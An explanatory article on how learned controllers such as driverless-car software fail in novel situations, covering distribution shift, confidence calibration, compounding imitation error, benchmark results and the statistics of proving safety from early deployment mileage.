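# How learned controllers behave in novel situations during early deployment, and why reacting and acting ahead both carry risk

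## What a learned controller is and what makes a situation novel

A learned controller is a system that chooses physical actions using at least one component trained on data. The best-known example is the software of a driverless car; others include the controllers of delivery drones and household robot arms, and some aircraft landing aids. Engineers train the component by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the wanted ones on many recorded or simulated examples, so nobody has to write a rule for every case. This method works well in situations that resemble the examples. Once companies began running cars with nobody at the wheel, it became a practical question how a controller behaves in situations unlike them, and how much anyone can know about this early in its use.

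Suppose such a car comes to a junction where a power cut has left every traffic signal dark. Drivers on the cross street are hesitating, and the software has a few seconds to slow the car, stop it or carry on. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and the cars then go in turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published after a power cut in San Francisco, the software may also request a "confirmation check" before the car moves. The request goes to remote assistance, meaning people at a distance who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), these people signal the safest action without taking control of the car, which then typically proceeds. Until an answer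 comes, the car needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour for when the main controller should not be trusted. In this case, the fallback is to stay where it is.

A situation is novel for a controller if it differs from the training data in a way that matters for choosing the right action. For a controller trained only on working traffic lights, a junction where the lights are out is novel. A paint colour that never appeared in the training data doesn't make the car ahead a novel situation, because the colour doesn't affect whether to brake.

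### The control loop and its learned parts

A controller of this kind runs a loop many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version for cars. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) collect raw data, and localisation compares the data with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes (actuation). The car moves, the sensors record the changed scene, and the loop repeats. At the dark junction, perception has to detect that signals are present but unlit, prediction has to estimate whether the van on the left will stop,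 and planning has to determine whose turn it is.

In a modular system, each of these steps is a separate program that passes on its results in a fixed format. Learned networks commonly do the perception and prediction, while planning and control may use hand-written rules or conventional optimisation. This makes debugging easier, since an engineer can look at the list of detected objects and find the wrong entry. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the fixed formats discard part of what the sensors recorded. For example, if the format for a traffic light allows only red, yellow and green, the perception program cannot report to the planner that a light is dark.

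An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one learned mapping from sensor data to steering and acceleration, or to a path. Training adjusts the whole mapping together, because the error in the final driving output passes back through every layer. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, as a single neural network that replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. Such a network may have no written rule about dark signals, and its behavior at the junction comes from the driving on which Tesla trained it.

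Most current designs fall somewhere in between. Guan and colleagues observe that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded word, and that many influential systems described this way keep internal maps, object lists or safety filters, but count as end-to-end because their developers train these parts towards the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another hybrid, in which a fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane beside it is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' movements and generate paths for the car, which a separate validation layer then checks. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving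 systems are more similar than people think* that the fast component is there for cases like an object appearing from behind a parked car.

Companies and researchers disagree about which design copes better with the unfamiliar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects the pure end-to-end approach because people cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision, an argument that also favours Waymo's own product. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful about very large driving models, which they say generalise better to new scenarios because their training covers far more of what happens on roads. But they grant that a model trained to copy human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse or absent, so developers add a second stage of training on rare and simulated cases. More training data makes more situations familiar, but some will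 remain unfamiliar under either design.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians define "unlike the training data" in terms of probability distributions. The training set is a finite list of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input, such as a camera image, and *y* is the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "stop". The theory treats these pairs as independent draws from the training distribution, *P*_train. Training produces a model *f* that computes an answer from an input. In use, the pairs come from a distribution *P*_test. If *P*_test differs from *P*_train, this is called a distribution shift, and the new data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) caution in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of OOD and often leave the meaning implicit.

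The joint probability of an input *x* and its answer *y* factors in two ways, *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*), and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift:** *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. A company trains a vision model on daytime images and runs the car at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the images now come from a region where the model had little to fit.
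- **Label shift:** *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the case of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Suppose that a blurred shape is four times as likely to arise from a pedestrian as from a post. Where one such object in twenty is a pedestrian, the shape is a pedestrian with a probability of about 17%; where one in five is, the probability is 50%. A detector that has absorbed the first country's proportions will underrate the danger in the second.
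- **Concept shift:** *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Most American cities allow a right turn at a red light after a stop, and New York City generally forbids it. Worn brakes have a similar effect on a model of the car's own motion, since the same pedal command at the same speed gives a longer stopping distance.

Usage of "label shift" also varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with a class that was missing from training. This case is harder because the model may have no output for the right answer. Moving a system to a new place can also involve several kinds of shift at once. The paper gives the example of a car built for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where vehicle types, weather and road layouts differ from what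 the designers expected. Cars also drive on the other side of the road there, which is concept shift.

### Where a particular model is competent

Distribution shift describes populations of inputs. It helps explain why a model's average error rises in a new city, but it is not enough to determine whether the model will be right about the junction now in front of the car. Sinha and colleagues therefore add a second view, functional uncertainty, which aims to identify one trained model's domain of competence, meaning the inputs on which its individual predictions deserve confidence.

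The two views differ most clearly when *P*_test equals *P*_train exactly. The model has still learned from a finite sample, which represents rare inputs badly. If a type of scene occurs once in a million and the training set holds one million independently drawn scenes, the probability that the set contains no example of it is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Yet a fleet that passes through ten million scenes a week will meet that type of scene about ten times a week. A single training example would not help much either, because training usually minimises the average error, and one scene in a million barely changes the average.

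*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) uses the simplest measure of competence. It defines the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}, where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. Retraining the network or changing its architecture will probably change this set, even if the roads stay the same. The definition treats all errors alike, which suits a classifier better than a car. Mistaking a bus for a lorry is an error, but the car brakes the same way for either, whereas missing a pedestrian may cause a death.

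For that reason, Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot, including what its planner does with a mistaken input and whether other components can compensate for it. They distinguish three timescales. On the shortest, the system has to prevent a single bad inference from becoming a failure. Over a whole trip, successive inputs depend on one another, as when one foggy image follows another, so errors can come in runs instead of averaging out. Over months, engineers have to decide which data to collect and when to retrain.

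### Unusual, unapproved and badly handled

People often use "out of distribution" for three different things: statistically unusual input, input from outside the operational design domain (ODD), and input on which the controller will choose badly. Any of these can occur without the others. The ODD is the set of operating conditions for which designers built an automated system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, includes weather and other environmental limits, geography, time of day and road characteristics among these conditions.

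A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is unusual, even on an approved street on a clear afternoon, but the costume does no harm if the controller brakes for any large object in its path. A car that strays one block past its approved area has left its operational design domain (ODD), but the street may resemble many in the training data, and the car may drive it perfectly. The boundary reflects what the company tested and what the regulator accepted, and the network's abilities do not change when the car crosses it.

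The dangerous case is an ordinary scene on an approved street that the controller gets wrong. Hodge and colleagues describe how this can happen in a traffic-sign detector. The developers choose the training settings that give the highest overall score, but the resulting model happens not to have learned one particular sign. They distinguish this gap from two others. A rare sign with too few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the data, while a Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe is outside the ODD.

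*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the same problem in aviation, where an image can look valid and yield a numerically confident output even though the network's internal features lack the content a sound estimate depends on. A geographical fence does not catch such images, and a detector of odd-looking images may miss them too. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), many detection methods test for atypical internal features or low confidence rather than whether an input came from another distribution.

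### Confidence and missing knowledge

Many learned components attach a confidence to each output, which a planner can use only if it reflects how often such outputs are right. A component is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that 90% of the predictions given 90% confidence come true. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so it can hold on average and fail where it is most needed. For example, suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections with 90% confidence, 950 in daytime and 50 at night. If 874 of the daytime detections (92%) and 26 of the night ones (52%) are right, the total is 900, and the detector is perfectly calibrated at that level. If the car then drives only at night, detections with 90% confidence will be right 52% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

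Uncertainty can also come from chance or from a lack of relevant data. Whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out is partly a matter of chance, so even a controller with unlimited training data could not predict it with certainty. Uncertainty from a lack of relevant data is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and more data could reduce it. Several models may fit the training data equally well and give the same answer at a familiar junction, yet give quite different answers at the dark one, because nothing in the data favoured one model over another. A controller that uses only one of these models gets a single answer, and the model's confidence score may not show that the others would have answered differently.

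### Reacting, acting ahead and stopping

A reactive decision responds to an observed hazard or fault, or to an alarm, while a proactive decision acts on a prediction before the hazard appears. At the dark junction, braking when the van on the left enters the crossing is reactive, and slowing down earlier because the van might fail to stop is proactive. Reacting rests on better evidence but leaves less room, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second. Acting early keeps that room but may respond to a danger that never comes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a roughly similar distinction between "operational" functions, which include immediate responses to avoid a crash, and "tactical" ones, which include deciding when to begin a manoeuvre and at what speed. However, its operational functions also include routine lane-keeping.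 Companies face the same choice for whole fleets when they suspend service either after cars have begun to stall or before a forecast storm arrives.

An automated vehicle that cannot continue seeks a minimal risk condition (MRC). The European rules of 2022 define this as a stable, stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash", so despite its name, an MRC need not be the state with the lowest risk available. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, lists a breakdown, a failure of the driving system and departure from the ODD among the occasions for seeking one. The vehicle may stop in a parking space or in the traffic lane. A stop in the lane is one of the examples in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guide to United Nations rules on automated driving.

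The draft UN regulation uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the contracting countries on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The engineering society SAE noted in *ADS* (2026) a gap in the draft's reporting rules, which do not require a report when a vehicle reaches this condition but has stopped in an unsafe place.

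### Why early deployment recurs

Early deployment is the first period of real use, before much field evidence exists. A product can go through it more than once, because a new city, road type or season changes the distribution of inputs. A major software version changes the model and which inputs it handles correctly, so evidence gathered on the old version carries over only partly. California's permit rules partly reflect this. Under the rules explained in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company that wants to change the operating parameters of its driverless testing must apply with data from operational testing, and approval starts a new two-year permit term.

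A larger fleet can also make a situation novel. Waymo says it adopted its confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a much larger fleet sent so many confirmation requests at once that answers came late.

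## How a learned controller goes wrong on unfamiliar input

Researchers have described four main ways that unfamiliar input leads a learned controller to a bad action. The controller may give a confident answer where it has little data, or its small errors may carry the car into states that no training example covers. It may also rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right action during training, or one part of the system may pass a mistake to the next.

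### Confident extrapolation

A trained network is a fixed formula that returns a result for any input of the right size, even if the training data contained nothing similar. So a planning network always returns a path, and a classifier always returns one of its classes.

The classifier's confidence usually comes from a function called softmax. The last layer computes a score *z* for each class, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

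*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a detector has three classes, car, pedestrian and post, and an image produces the scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives "car" a confidence of 54.6/58.3, or 94%. If another image produces −6, −9 and −10, each ten lower, the confidence is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An object that fits none of the classes can therefore get the same confidence as a clear view of a car, if one class outscores the others by the same margins.

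A network's confidence can even rise as its input moves away from the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces. An input that moves far enough in one direction ends up in a single piece, where the scores change at a constant rate and the gap between the top score and the rest generally keeps growing. If scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 8, 2 and 0, the confidence for "car" rises from 94% to 99.7%, although no data supports the increase. Training does not correct this, because it measures errors only on the training examples. Camera pixels have a limited range, so this argument explains a tendency but does not prove that every strange image gets a high score. Sinha and colleagues note that, in practice, softmax outputs are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution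 data.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested an extreme case in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, by blocking the road with a wall. In four of five cases, the wall carried a full-size photograph of a road. SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, planned a path along the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph. The researchers examined four models closely, and all four scored zero, despite nearly perfect scores on the matching ordinary routes. One of them, TransFuser++, also had lidar, which detects a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

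### The highway study of 2020

An older experiment, now mainly of historical interest, shows the same mechanism in a system simple enough to follow in numbers. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. The agent drove a simulated 16-metre truck and trailer at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h) among 25 cars on a three-lane, one-way highway. Once a second it chose one of ten actions, including changing lanes and braking hard at 4 m/s². It earned a reward for speed and lost 10 points for a collision. The cars' desired speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s, so stationary vehicles were outside the training distribution.

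The standard version of the agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. After training, it collided only occasionally in ordinary test episodes. The researchers then placed a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, with slower traffic alongside that prevented a lane change. The truck's sensors had a range of 200 metres. Braking hard from 25 m/s, at 4 m/s², takes about 78 metres, so the agent had roughly 120 metres, or nearly five seconds, to start braking. The DQN agent braked too late and hit the vehicle.

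The network received each car's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20 m/s. When the truck is at its top speed of 25 m/s, a car doing 15 m/s gives an input of −0.5. A stationary car gives −1.25, which is outside the range of −1 to 1 that the researchers designed the inputs for, so the network has to extrapolate.

Hoel and colleagues also built an agent from ten networks trained on different samples of the experience. From far away, this agent's highest estimate was also for keeping its speed, and acting on it would have caused a crash. But once the stopped vehicle came within sensor range, the ten networks disagreed by more than a preset limit, and a fixed rule made the truck brake hard. The agent avoided the crash because it had a measure of disagreement and a rule for using it, although its estimates were no better suited to stationary vehicles than the DQN's.

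### Compounding error

Many driving models learn by imitating an expert's steering and speed in recorded scenes, all of them from positions the expert's driving led to. In use, the model's own output determines its next input. If it steers slightly wide, the next image shows the road from a position the expert was never in. The next error is then likely to be larger, and the car drifts further from the recorded examples.

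Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a journey has *T* steps, each scored 0 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly. Let *e* be the probability that the imitator chooses wrongly in a state the expert would have reached.

1. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done just what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The probability that its first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most *e*.
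2. After a mistake at step *t*, the imitator may be in a state unlike any in its data. In the worst case it never recovers, and it loses that step and all the later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come, the expected loss is at most *e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2.

So the loss grows with the square of the journey's length. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the sum is 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5 bad steps. The general bound is *T*²*e*, here 10, because Ross and Bagnell let *e* be an average over the journey. All the error can then fall on the first step, giving a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected loss would be only *Te*, or 0.1.

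In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published dataset aggregation (DAgger), a training method that comes close to this lower figure. Engineers let the learner drive, ask the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat. The error rate *e* now refers to the learner's own states, including those that follow its mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps is *Te*. This assumes that the learner can reach the same low error rate on these more difficult states, and that the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. If recovery takes up to *u* steps, the bound becomes *uTe*, and after a swerve into a wall *u* may be the number of steps left in the journey.

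Current driving models still have this problem. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found that the training data for the driving model SimLingo contained few near-collisions, although the model often met them when it drove in simulation. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failures on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. The researchers let the model drive and had an expert program with access to the simulator's true state take over, in some runs just before a crash became unavoidable. They then retrained the model on about 51,000 of the resulting samples. Its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for violations, rose from 85 to 90 on Bench2Drive and from 22 to 44 on Longest6 v2, where routes are about ten times as long. The larger gain on longer routes fits the theory, although Longest6 v2 also penalises slow driving. The quality of the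 expert mattered too. When the researchers simulated the corrections that a commonly used expert program gave for the moments before a crash, about 30% still led to a collision.

More training on recordings alone can make a controller perform worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how often the AutoVLA model got safely through a target scenario. The rate fell from 59.5% to 22.7% after open-loop training, in which the model's actions do not affect what it sees next. The rate was 78.5% after two rounds of training in which its actions did affect what it saw.

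### Learning the wrong cue

Recordings show what the expert did but not why, so a network trained on them can learn to rely on the wrong cue. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this failure "causal confusion" in 2019. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. When the light is on in a recorded frame, the driver nearly always keeps braking, so a network can match the expert well by braking whenever the light is on, even on recordings it wasn't trained on. When the network drives, a pedestrian may appear while the light is off. The network then doesn't brake, so the light stays off. The network drives better when the light is covered, even though it has less information.

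Fail2Drive exposes similar cues at simulated roadworks. The benchmark scores models from 0 to 100 by averaging their driving score and success rate. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0, a planner that gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones but left the large sign in place. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone would. Relying on a single wrong cue can therefore make a model both miss an obstacle and swerve needlessly.

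Other traffic can also act as a cue. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly removed surrounding vehicles from simulated scenes. The models they tested drove worse, even though fewer vehicles should make driving easier.

A driving model can also rely on recognising places from its training data. NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, scores planned paths on recorded scenes from four cities. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained new versions of three sensor-based models on a split that keeps training and test areas apart, and compared them with the originals on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either version had seen in training. The new versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, against 1.5 points for a baseline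 that has no sensors and so cannot recognise a place. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the loss was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere, and its share of complete failures rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The original versions of two models also drew road layouts that no camera could see. Because the streets are real, this is stronger evidence than a simulator result, but the scenes are recordings, so errors could not compound.

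### Errors passed between modules

Suppose the prediction module forecasts that the van on the left will stop at the junction with the dark signals. The planner receives a path for the van that ends at the line, finds no overlap with its own path and sends the car across. If the van keeps going, the car drives into its path, even though every calculation after the forecast was correct. If the prediction module passes on only the most likely path, the planner can't allow for a 20% chance that the van won't stop. A planner that searches for the quickest safe path may also tend to choose paths that depend on such errors, because a gap that exists only in the forecast makes a quick path look safe.

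The same dependence exists inside networks that have no separate modules. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the future positions of vehicles from a driving network's internal numbers. In near-collisions, the information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late to help with planning. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to correct a mistaken forecast, the car's own plan, as read by another probe, moved towards a safer path. This is good evidence that the forecast influences the plan, though the researchers showed the improvement only in decoded plans, not in completed drives.

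Correct perception does not guarantee a good plan either. On a road completely blocked by vehicles, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which had the true positions, did worst of the four models there, with a drop of 69.5%. A perception error may also do no harm. TransFuser++ often misjudged the orientation of oddly parked cars but sometimes steered around them anyway.

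### Recent tests on familiar and unfamiliar routes

Scores on recorded scenes are a poor guide to how these mechanisms combine when a model drives for itself. A version of *DriveZero* (2026) beat the human driver's score on NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes, but the model averaged 46.6 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulation it was not specifically trained for. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the size of the drop means little, but a better-than-human score on recordings evidently did not rule out substantial failures in simulation.

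Fail2Drive measures the effect of unfamiliarity more directly. It has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, with the same location and traffic in each pair. One route uses a standard scenario, and the other changes a single feature, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, whose success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. They also extended a rule-based program, which had access to the simulator's true state, to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so nearly all of the altered routes can be driven.

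Across the four strongest models, the combined score fell by an average of 7.2% when a model had to slow or stop as usual for something that looked different, and by 53.6% when it needed a behaviour that was rare in the training data, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. SimLingo hit pedestrians walking along its lane in 87% of cases, and its language output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

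*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested newer models on the same routes, with and without an added layer that checks each planned path and looks for an alternative if the path fails. The table gives success rates from these two studies and from Zhong and colleagues.

| Model | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (exact object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 |
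| SimLingo (vision-language model) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| SimLingo after RoG-DAgger training | 80.0% | 66.0% | 14.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | 21.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 4.7 |

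Newer driving models succeed more often on both familiar and altered routes, but the difference between the two success rates has hardly shrunk. BridgeDrive fails on one in four altered routes and one in twenty familiar ones.

Building the driver on a large pretrained model has not closed the gap by itself. SimLingo lost more than TransFuser++, although TransFuser++ had the advantage of lidar. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models on the familiar scenarios of Bench2Drive, and even there the results give no sign that size is enough. BevAD, with at least 25 million trainable parameters, succeeded on 72.7% of routes, while AutoVLA, with at least 1.5 billion, succeeded on 57.7%. The models differ in sensors and training data, so this is not a clean test of size. Ling and colleagues also ran SimLingo with and without the text it generates before acting. The text improved driving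 on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%.

Training on relevant data can matter more than model size. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) compared models on a dataset of junctions where every driver must stop. Models with 8 billion parameters generally outperformed those with 2 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter model with extra training on such junctions did far better than a 34-billion-parameter model.

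Large general-purpose models have helped more as supervisors of a separate driving model. In *AutoAgent0*, Anthropic's Opus 5 helps check the scene and, when the driving model's plan fails a rule-based check, selects a manoeuvre such as reversing or passing an obstacle. This cut SparseDriveV2's gap from 21.3 points to 4.7. Part of the gain came from better object detection, for which the researchers trained additional pedestrian and obstacle detectors. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both did better in this role than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which more often described things that were not in the scene. However, each recovery decision takes seconds. The recovery manoeuvres also led to more collisions than simply braking, 0.145 per route compared with 0.05, though SparseDriveV2 alone had 0.445.

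*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar gain with a vision-language model of only 2 billion parameters, which proposes tasks for hand-built driving skills to carry out. Before the system was adapted to Fail2Drive, it raised average success over familiar and altered routes from 67.2% to 80.0% for SimLingo and from 64.0% to 82.0% for another model, AutoMoT. Huang, Wang and colleagues later revised the skills using Fail2Drive and reached 92.0% with SimLingo and 89.0% with AutoMoT, but by then many of the situations were no longer new to the system. It typically responded in about a tenth of a second, though some responses took longer. All of these gains come from simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that results on Fail2Drive carry over to real roads.

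## What cannot yet be known when a system is first deployed

Simulated routes can show that a controller fails in some unfamiliar situation, but not how often that situation arises on real roads. A company learns this by driving, and at launch it has driven few miles under real service conditions. Serious accidents are so rare per mile that even a dangerous system usually has none at first. A car ten times as deadly as the average American driver would have about a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without a death.

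### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of a fatal accident in every mile, independently of all other miles. Its probability of completing *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one that would have produced such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

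*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if no events occur in *n* miles, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but a million miles without a death rules out only death rates above three per million miles, about 275 times the American average.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the same reasoning to estimate how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *n* = 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

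This is the most favourable case, and a single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 deaths would occur. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

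According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to 275 million, but the formula assumes a single unchanging system, and Waymo's total covers many software releases. Waymo also considers the mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Situations nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to an event that engineers have defined in advance, such as a death. Engineers also need to know what share of the fleet's future encounters will be of types it has never met. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this share in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of encounters so far and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is roughly *N*₁/*N*.

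The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type as *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of unusual encounters logged and *N*₁ is the number whose type appears only once. Each of those *N*₁ encounters would have been new given all the others, because removing it from the log would leave no other example of its type. If a company has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and 400 are the only one of their type, the method estimates that about 4% of the next unusual encounters will be of types the company has never seen. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into types. It also assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones, so it doesn't hold for a new city. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new types are.

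A growing fleet can meet more new situations each day even as they become rarer per mile. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and meets a new type of situation every 10,000 miles, or ten a day. If the fleet grows to a million miles a day and novelty per mile halves, it meets one every 20,000 miles, or fifty a day. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, attributes the rising concern about unusual situations to this growth in exposure as robotaxi services expand.

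### The heavy-tail argument

Whether enough driving can reveal every kind of dangerous surprise depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, meet about 1,000 surprises, and fix every kind they see.

- **With 100 kinds of surprise**, each occurring once in 100 million miles, every kind turns up about ten times. With luck, the developers fix them all.
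- **With 100,000 kinds**, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the developers see only about 1% of the kinds. After they have fixed these, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Engineers can judge how much testing will help from the Good–Turing estimate, but not from the car's average failure rate at the start, which is the same in both cases. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind would appear repeatedly in the log, so the estimate would be near zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%.

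A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very many rare events together make up a large part of the risk. Koopman put a question mark after the term in 2018, and nobody has shown exactly how heavy the tail is for driving. But so many kinds of rare event could plausibly arise because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, 100 familiar features of a street scene can form 161,700 combinations of three. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

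The argument assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise and no others. But training a learned controller on a deer in the road may also help it with a cow, and retraining may fail to remove even the surprise it targets, as when it did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough, so the car also needs a way to detect surprises and remain safe during them. As of 2026, Koopman thinks that catching enough rare cases in training is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that remote assistants make up for much of the gap.

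### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides road mileage, companies have design reviews, track tests and simulations, which may give them good reason to expect a low accident rate. Bayesian statistics can combine this expectation with a driving record, but it ordinarily requires a *prior*, meaning a probability for every possible accident rate, set before the driving begins. Nobody can justify a prior in such detail, so Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, for instance 90% confidence that the rate is below some goal. Among the priors that fit this statement, the calculation uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

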